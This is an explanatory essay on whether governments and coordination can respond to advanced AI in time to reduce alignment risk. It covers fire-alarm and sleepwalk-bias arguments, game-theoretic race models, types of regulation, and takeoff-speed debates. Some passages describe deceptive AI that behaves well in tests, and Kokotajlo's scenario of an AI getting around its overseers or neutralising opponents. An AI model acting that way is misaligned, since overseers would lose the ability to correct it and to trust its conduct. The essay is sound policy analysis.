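# Will governments respond to advanced AI in time? Coordination and regulation as ways to reduce alignment risk

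## The question and the two opening positions

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Alignment risk is the risk that a capable AI system pursues other aims and causes severe or irreversible harm. The problem arises because developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that look right, rather than writing the aims in by hand. A system can learn to produce such outputs without learning the aim behind them. In a weak system, this leads to mistakes that someone can correct. The worry is about systems that can act for long periods without supervision, conceal what they are doing or resist correction. It is greatest for superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

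Much of the effort to reduce this risk is technical research, but some people also look to politics, mainly because of competition. A safe system may cost more or take longer to build than an equally capable unsafe one. Researchers call this difference the alignment tax, and a company or country that takes it on alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Coordination, in which companies or states jointly accept limits that none would accept alone, would remove much of that disadvantage, and regulation could bind those who would rather not take part. Either might also give researchers more time, which matters if the technical problem turns out to be hard.

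Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November for the evaluation non-profit METR that the abilities of AI models are growing fast and getting harder to measure. The gains are clearest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer; when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged not one of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also estimated that the models of one leading developer, Anthropic, had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly thanks to help from AI itself, with human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

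### Five steps and two clocks

A successful government response to a danger has five steps: a sign of the danger appears, people notice it and understand what it means, officials decide on a rule, agencies and companies carry it out, and the rule reduces the danger. The response lag is the time from the first clear sign to the last step, and for major legislation it is commonly years. The time available runs from the same sign to the point after which a rule can no longer prevent the harm. Governments respond in time if the response lag is shorter than the time available.

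Both clocks start at the same sign, so choosing a different event as the first clear one shifts both by the same amount and does not change which runs out first. The choice matters a great deal, though, when someone uses the lag from another technology as an estimate, because ten years counted from a laboratory warning differs from ten years counted from the first deaths.

Nobody knows how long governments have to respond to advanced AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real work tasks AI can complete are much shorter than benchmark results imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, governments have more time than the fastest forecasts suggest.

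Whether governments reduce alignment risk depends on what they regulate as well as how quickly they act. Officials may never reach a decision, or may reach one too late. They may also promptly pass a rule that works as intended but addresses a different harm. A good law against deepfakes, for example, would not reduce alignment risk. People who agree that governments will regulate AI can therefore disagree about whether this will help.

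### Smoke without an alarm

The best-known pessimistic argument began as advice to researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) in response to people who planned to delay alignment work until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) was visibly close. He thought that no such moment would come.

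Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley ran in 1968. Groups of three students were filling out a questionnaire when smoke began to enter the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75% of the time, while a student sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. Each person looks to the others for a cue, sees that they seem calm, and stays calm too. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back more from fear of embarrassment than from doubt about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door (he could not recall ever hearing an alarm that signaled a real fire), but it gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

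He argues that AI will produce warning signs, but never one clear enough to serve as an alarm. Most people can't tell that a breakthrough is getting closer until it has almost happened. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Wright and Fermi were the people who knew most about these problems. Everyone else judges by average knowledge, but the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows.

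Milestones also do not settle how close AGI is, because the first impressive feats AI achieves tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than they had thought. Expert forecasts do not help much either. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which researchers put even odds on full automation of all occupations in 121 years, while those asked a similar question put even odds on machines outdoing people at every task in 44 years. The signs that leading scientists say would convince them, such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI with current tools, will appear only when AGI more or less exists.

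He also describes what he calls the law of continued failure. Suppose a country protects its citizens' bank accounts with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. He reasons that it will not fix the system after thieves expose a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn that lesson would not have built such a system in the first place. By the same logic, authorities that mishandle the early evidence about AI will mishandle the later evidence. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has since made a similar argument about warning shots, events short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger evident.

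The argument about disputed evidence seems stronger than the law of continued failure because it includes a mechanism and several examples, though they are hand-picked. Yudkowsky supports the law with an illustration and does not count how often institutions reform after a shock and how often they fail to. A roomful of students may need common knowledge before anyone moves, but a legislature needs only a majority, and officials often make rules on evidence that experts still dispute.

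### The brain in the basement

Yudkowsky's view of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, made the outlook worse still. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, transcribed in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team finds some deep new insights, combines them with published research, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Each improvement then helps it find the next. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such scenarios usually unfold over days, weeks or maybe months. If outsiders see nothing beforehand, even the best government would have almost no time to respond.

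Hanson thought the scenario had a small chance of coming true, enough to justify some people working on it. He said innovation comes from many people making improvements and copying one another's. He also thought a mind's power comes mostly from how much it knows, and that an isolated machine could not acquire that much knowledge quickly. Even the industrial revolution, one of the great accelerations in economic history, gave the first places to industrialize only a limited lead, because others could trade with them and copy them.

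An earlier exchange between the two men, from December 2008, bears more directly on governments. Yudkowsky had written that his argument would hold even if takeoff lasted two years rather than one week. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. So the time governments have to respond depends on secrecy as well as speed, and a government that could see inside AI projects would gain time without slowing them down.

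The basement and the missing alarm are separate arguments, although people often treat them as one. In the basement scenario, the response fails because no sign appears. In the missing-alarm argument, signs may be plentiful and public, but people can still disagree about what they mean. The companies that now build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are large and conspicuous. Newsroom America noted that Anthropic had recently listed on the stock market when METR's November results came out. The prominence of these companies counts against the basement scenario as Yudkowsky literally described it, but not against the missing-alarm argument. His defenders, though, read the basement as a claim about how capable a few insights could make a small system, not as a forecast of who would build it.

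### Sleepwalk bias

Optimists start from predicted disasters that never happened. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert listed Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and resource depletion, and the Y2K computer bug. He thought that in most of these cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked to prevent it, and that the forecasters had failed to account for that work. He called this error sleepwalk bias.

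Schubert traced it to two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. People also confuse predictions, which describe what the speaker expects to happen, with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. An unconditional prediction of disaster moves an audience more than a conditional warning does, so anyone hoping to spur action has a reason to make one, and the resulting forecast is too gloomy. Schubert treated this as only one reason to discount pessimism. He added that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too, presumably because people who believe them relax.

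Readers quickly offered counterexamples. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War but failed. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours and still did not fill the lifeboats. One reader doubted that some of the well-known near misses had ever been real dangers, and another pointed out that measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody had.

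Schubert responded by listing conditions under which people do sleepwalk into disaster. The catastrophe may come too fast for anyone to react. People may be unable to tell whether it is coming, as before the financial crisis of 2008. Even if they see it coming, it may lack salience, meaning that voters give it too little weight compared with more immediate concerns. His example was climate change. Conflict or free-riding may hinder the response, or the problem may prove technically harder than expected.

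The list of conditions is more useful than the bias for judging AI. Schubert named AGI as a possible case of a danger that is hard to observe. Rivalry clearly tempts companies and states to free-ride, and alignment may well prove harder than it looks. An optimist about AI has to show that these conditions are absent, or at least weak.

### An inattentive humanity?

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, took up that task in November 2023. He objected to what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity", which he found, usually unstated, in many stories about AI risk. In one of them, by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-assisted virus kills about a thousand people and the public forgets AI disasters as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert had found this implausible because people understand oil spills, whereas the story's harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology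 that was growing more powerful every year. Barnett thought events had strengthened Schubert's point. While AI was still doing little harm, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain was hosting an international summit, Congress had held a hearing, and leading scientists had signed a statement warning of extinction.

He gave three reasons for expecting the attention to last:

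- People think ahead, and they frequently rely on well-informed experts.
- AI abilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so people will have time to study failures in weaker systems.
- Not being killed by AI is a natural thing to care about.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about gradual growth, which rules out the basement scenario. If that claim is wrong, people will have no time to act on their foresight and concern.

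Barnett gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Alignment researchers worry most about a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing other aims. He had in mind requirements such as testing a model rigorously in a simulation, altering its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and interrogating it in that state, using a second model as a lie detector, and inspecting a model's internal workings for hidden motives. He did not claim that any of these would be foolproof.

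Some critics answered that people worried about catastrophic AI had worked hard for the measures of 2023, so those measures could not show what governments do unprompted. China and the European Union are partial counterexamples, since China regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and the EU drafted its AI Act before such worries were widespread. Those efforts show that governments want to regulate AI, but they are much weaker evidence that governments want to reduce alignment risk. Other critics doubted that anyone yet knew how to test for deception, in which case a government could do exactly what Barnett forecast without removing the danger.

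Barnett shared some of this unease. He expected regulation by default and feared that it would be hasty or clumsy. His example was the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself did not infringe copyright. The act may also have discouraged cryptography research.

### What later events can test

Yudkowsky predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would bring general agreement that AGI is near and that action is due. He expected prominent heads of AI research groups to keep deriding the fear almost to the end, and authorities that had misjudged earlier signs to misjudge later ones. If the public panicked, he thought, it would be for terrible reasons and over relatively trivial dangers. The prediction about agreement is hard to refute before AGI exists, because someone will always dissent. It is easier to check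 what governments did after each incident and which harms they addressed.

In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all frontier laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed with it. Yudkowsky had expected the disagreement, but he had not expected heads of leading laboratories to ask for a slowdown.

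Barnett predicted that regulations would become stricter and broader as AI grew more capable and the public more afraid. It would count against him if rules stayed the same or loosened while capability rose. A grave AI incident that the public forgot within days would count against both him and Schubert. A new statute alone would settle little, because Yudkowsky could call it misdirected and Barnett never promised that every rule would be good. The content of the rules therefore matters more than their number. Barnett's forecast runs to the end of 2034, and until then the main evidence will be whether American rules for the most powerful models move towards or away from the kind of testing he described.

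## What coordination and regulation can do about alignment risk

A rule can reduce alignment risk only by changing what developers do, so it matters why a developer who knows about the danger might still neglect it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warned that competing teams may divert resources from safety to get ahead, even if they understand how hard alignment is. The alignment tax explains why, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

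Suppose two companies are competing for a market worth $100 billion to whoever gets there first, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one company makes its system safe, it spends $2 billion and the delay lowers its chance of winning to 30%. That is an expected loss of $20 billion, so the total cost of safety, or "alignment tax", is $22 billion. If both companies do the safety work, each has a 50% chance again and the tax falls to $2 billion. Coordination therefore removes the part of the tax that comes from falling behind a rival, and technical research can reduce the rest by making safety cheaper.

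A company deciding whether to pay for safety will also tend to count only the harm to itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which developers that skip precautions move faster and save money, but a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so each has some reason to be careful. A serious alignment failure could harm everyone, including a rival that had paid for safety, so paying for safety would protect a company much less than it does in the model.

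### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether restraint can last depends on the payoffs. Suppose companies A and B are competing, and the winner gets 10 and the loser 0. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning and nothing goes wrong, so each can expect 5. A company that races while its rival holds back always wins, but 20% of the time its system causes a disaster that destroys the prize, so it can expect 8. If both race, each can expect 4. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

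| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets 8 rather than 5 if B holds back, and 4 rather than 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 4, although both would get 5 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises to hold back do not solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep its own.

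Now suppose that each company also loses 20 if a disaster happens, whoever caused it. A 20% chance of losing 20 lowers each company's expected payoff by 4 whenever somebody races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

A now prefers restraint if B restrains (5 against 4) and racing if B races (0 against −4). This is an assurance game, also known as a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, the game becomes an assurance game when each company would lose more than 15 in a disaster, or one and a half times the prize.

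Some people say that the United States must build superintelligence because China will if it doesn't. They are assuming something like the first table. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out this claim and disputes it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing count against it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, then a race to build it makes both great-power war and loss of control more likely, and a state that cares most about its survival should prefer mutual restraint. Winning may also be worth less than it seems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the AI itself might win the race.

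*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how harmful a catastrophe would have to be for two states to pause rather than race. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, its formulas give two thresholds. If the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if the other does. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races, because a state that pauses still has some chance of winning, and would win safely. If the loser would keep 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 5.9.

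Losing control of the future would presumably be more than nine times as bad for any government as winning would be good. But governments act on the harm and probability they believe in, and the 15% probability is the researchers' own reading of expert surveys. The researchers also treat each state as a single rational player that chooses once, and two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. When the states are unequal, another possible outcome under the formulas is that the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a repeated race game were pushed towards unsafe choices by their position in the race.

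### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can also be more or less careful, rather than simply safe or unsafe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model that allows for this. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

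Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. A high *μ* means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. A win is worth 0.8 to the team, since that is the chance it ends well, so the higher chance of winning adds 0.008 to its expected value. But the team wins about half the time, and when it does, the risk of disaster is now one percentage point higher, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting safety, and the other team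 has the same incentive.

As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, so a team gains less by cutting safety further. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain equals the loss and both teams stop cutting, leaving a 50% probability of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both took full precautions. With *n* teams, safety settles at *μ*/(*en*), or at 1 if that figure is above 1.

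Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* equal to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
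| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger throughout the table, with an exception at high values of *μ* when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also gives a reason to prefer fewer firms, since splitting an industry among more of them shifts its resources towards speed.

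Surprisingly, ignorance of capabilities makes the race safer, because no team can tell that the race is close. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it leads by 0.1 and enmity is 1, it sets safety at 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

Later work suggests that transparency about AI capabilities can reduce risk, although this result seems to imply the opposite. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information can raise or lower the risk. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and openness can correct a country's false belief that it is behind, which would otherwise lead it to race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) concludes that revealing capabilities reduces the risk on balance,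 unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and never react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When this hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is high, keeping a safe pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. At intermediate levels, either can happen. In one of their examples, a leader whose rival keeps racing would earn only about 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing, but that loss is enough to make it race.

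Information helps in this model because a firm will keep to a safe pace if it knows that a rival would notice a breach and punish it by racing. If companies keep new models secret for long enough before release, a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rivals respond, and firms then stop keeping to the safe pace when the risk is moderate. The model seems a better guide to AI than a game that teams play once, since developers watch one another for years.

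However, fear of disaster does not always produce restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers the case where the danger from existing systems persists after a firm stops. Firms then weigh how much risk the next step would add. If the danger is already severe and further steps add little, firms have less of a future to protect and race for longer. Doubts about whether a rival is rational can make this worse, to the point where every equilibrium may include a ruinous race.

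### What each kind of rule changes

Disclosure rules change what rivals know about one another, and their effect depends partly on what companies have to reveal. Disclosing capabilities could intensify a close race, as Armstrong and colleagues found, or make cheating easier to spot, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Disclosing safety precautions shows competitors that they will not be alone in taking on the extra burden of safety.

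Outside audits make such disclosures believable. That may be enough in an assurance game, where a company that can confirm its rival's restraint has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same company would use that knowledge to race ahead, so audits need to come with penalties.

Liability makes racing less profitable. Suppose that, in the first payoff table, the company whose system causes a disaster must pay damages. Damages above 15 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and damages above 40, four times the prize, would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and a severe enough disaster may leave nobody to sue. A fine for racing, charged whether or not anything goes wrong, would have the same two effects above 3 and 4 respectively, and a regulator can collect it before anyone gets hurt.

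Licensing can set a minimum safety level. In the two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice*, a minimum of 0.9 would cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. Each team would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. Limiting the number of licences would also reduce the number of competitors, although critics of government intervention warn that this would protect incumbents.

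Countries may hold back from regulating for fear of losing to rivals that do not. In the same model, if the floor binds only one team and the other knows it, the unregulated team does best with a safety level of about 0.75, because a small cut is enough to get ahead of such a careful opponent. It wins about 64% of the time, and the probability of disaster is about 20%. The regulated team loses ground but still does better than in the unregulated race, with an expected payoff of 0.33. The model is very simple, but it shows that a rule can reduce the risk without covering everyone.

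A pause or ban removes the option of racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause also lets safety research catch up. If safety advances half as fast as unrestrained development and capability is a year ahead, catching up takes two years. Until then, the danger persists because existing systems remain in use. A permanent ban does not depend on safety research succeeding, but it has to hold indefinitely.

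Other arrangements reduce enmity by giving the loser a share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong's model a promise by the winner to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away two-thirds, and companies value donated money half as much as money they keep, enmity in effect halves. For two teams with full information and an initial enmity of 1, that lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. States could make a similar bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

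### What rules leave undone

All these models assume that developers can build a safe system if they are willing to spend enough. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, no company can make one fully safe, however much it spends. A strict licensing rule would then in effect ban these systems, and a lax one would allow unsafe systems. Regulators would also need to measure safety, and critics of Barnett's forecast doubted that anyone could yet test a model for deception.

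Rules on developers also get harder to enforce as the cost of training AI falls. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule covering models above a fixed level of ability would have to cover ever smaller developers. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to prepare for dangerous AI as well as try to prevent it.

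A common objection to pausing is also based on falling costs. While large training runs stop, chips keep getting cheaper and researchers keep finding better methods. Critics call the resulting stock of unused hardware and ideas an overhang. If costs fell tenfold during a two-year pause, a developer with the same budget could then make in one jump the progress it would otherwise have made in several steps. Testers could not learn from the systems in between, which would be a serious loss for optimists like Barnett, who count on those lessons.

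Supporters of a pause can reply that the leap would at most bring AI to the level it would have reached sooner without a pause. Much of the overhang might also never build up, because companies buy AI chips expecting to use them, and a long pause would cut orders and the money available for designing better chips. This argument is weaker for ideas, which researchers can develop with modest equipment, and it hardly applies to a short pause, since companies would keep buying chips in preparation for the restart. A government could avoid the leap by raising a limit on training in small steps instead of lifting it all at once. The objection is therefore strongest against a short pause with a fixed end date. Fudenberg and Koh do not account for it, since in their model a firm that stops can later resume at its old top speed but no faster.

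### Main hope or supporting role

Delay helps more the closer researchers are to solving alignment. Suppose they have a 10% chance of solving it in any given year. Two extra years would give them a 19% chance, and seven years would give them slightly better than even odds. If the yearly chance is 1%, two years would give them only about a 2% chance, and they would need 69 years to reach even odds.

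In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training does not let companies choose what their systems end up wanting, and that with a superintelligence nobody would get a second try. Since they do not expect a technical solution in time, they put their hopes in an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They also think that government and industry are each relying on the other to deal with the risk. In an online supplement to the book, *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), they report that policymakers in Washington often believe that companies have their AI under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. Their example from industry is the head of Google, who called the risk pretty high but thought that humanity would be more likely to rally as the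 risk grew.

Others see coordination as a way to support technical work. Amodei's call to slow down was meant to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that technical work also supports coordination, since faster safety research reduces what a firm can gain by racing and so makes restraint easier to sustain. People who take this view have reason to worry about a pause that keeps alignment researchers from studying newer models, because some failures may appear only in more capable systems. Pessimists doubt that researchers could learn enough about dangerous systems from failures in systems too weak to be dangerous.

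A conditional ban could satisfy both camps for a while. Roussel and colleagues recount that in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. Such a ban could last only a few years if alignment research succeeded, but it would have to stay in place if the research failed.

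## Whether automation of the economy would prompt governments to act

None of these rules helps until a government adopts it. Many optimists expect automation of the economy to prompt governments to do so, but each step of their argument rests on an assumption that may be false. They reason that AI will take over a large share of paid work while people can still control it, and that nobody could miss a change that large. Voters would lose jobs and treasuries would lose tax revenue, so governments would act while they still could.

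| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI automates much work before it becomes uncontrollable | Useful abilities arrive before dangerous ones, and firms adopt them quickly |
| Nobody can miss the change | It stands out from the economy's ordinary ups and downs, and people blame AI for it |
| Voters and treasuries suffer | The people who lose work have political weight, and new revenue doesn't make up for the lost taxes |
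| Governments act in time | They restrain the development of AI, instead of only compensating the people it harms, and do so before anyone loses control |

### Slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known case for expecting visible change first. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. A four-year doubling would require growth of 19% a year, nearly twice the pace of China's boom decades, which every finance ministry would notice.

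The word "slow" can mislead, because Christiano's slow takeoff would be "moderate" on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale. The research group AI Impacts notes that Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years.

Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. He thought this weaker AI might increase economic growth to about 50% a year, some years before better systems raised it to 100%. Policymakers would have time to understand what was happening and respond. But he added that the whole process might take only a few years, and that people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

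Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that the slower the takeoff, the more effort should go into steering governments and companies. In a sudden takeoff, the first team to build the AI would control the outcome and could do everything right without lobbying anyone.

Whether economic growth would give governments warning depends on how fast AI output grows. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an AI sector that starts tiny and grows faster than the rest of the economy. The sector hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate the economy, so gradual technical progress looks abrupt in the growth figures.

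A reply to the post tests this with an example. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was about 1, so the total rose from 101 to 200 over those four years. Even slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling. Under these assumptions, Christiano's condition holds.

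If AI output grows tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 12.5. Total output would have risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years, which is ordinary growth. A government watching the statistics would see little to worry about.

Even a gradual takeoff could leave lawmakers short of time. In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. A major law often takes about three years to pass, so a legislature that started work at the 20% mark might finish only when AI could do every job. Lawmakers might also miss that mark, because AI could be able to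 do a fifth of jobs before it had replaced a fifth of workers.

### Losing control before growth accelerates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but they might result from different abilities, after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities and delays match.

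He gives two scenarios in which they don't match. In one, new AI products take years to spread through the economy, while a deceptive AI needs much less time because it only has to neutralise its opponents. Growth then goes from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%. In the other, a government and a leading company pool their computing power and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is far too expensive to transform the economy, but clever enough to get around its overseers.

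Kokotajlo also points to European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying on the analogy, and one important difference is that governments have the authority to regulate AI companies, which the Aztecs did not have over Spain. But the example shows that power can shift decisively long before economic growth accelerates.

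According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded. He replied that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, and that companies could deploy a system widely enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. The dispute is therefore partly about how long firms take to adopt a new tool, which researchers can measure.

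Yudkowsky expects even less warning than Kokotajlo. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he predicted that growth would stay near its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Similarly, an AI that could drive would still need permission to use the roads. If he is right, the rules that slow the spread of AI also delay the economic disruption that is supposed to alert governments.

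Yudkowsky also doubted that a visible shock would lead to a sensible response. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky replied that the world had panicked about Covid too, but that rich countries with enough vaccine for themselves had not rushed to build more factories, and that the US drug regulator had kept to its leisurely pace.

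Covid is also evidence on the other side, because governments reacted fast to the job losses. Congress passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion in March 2020, before US unemployment peaked at nearly 15% in April. Most of that money replaced lost income and kept businesses going. If AI threw millions out of work, a government could respond just as quickly with financial relief and do nothing about AI development.

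Governments might also notice gradual progress in AI without any change in economic growth. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, an essay that doubted AI would do much for the economy, points out that such doubts count only against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, since AI could still improve step by step while the economy barely changed. In Kokotajlo's scenario with the deceptive AI, profitable weaker systems and the pace of research have already alarmed people. He rejects growth as a measure of danger but does not claim that the danger would go unnoticed.

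### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect economic change to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but gradually. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use the product, and diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms and society. Each stage faces obstacles, and a better model does not remove those at the later stages.

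Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Early figures for AI use also look less dramatic when measured in hours. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

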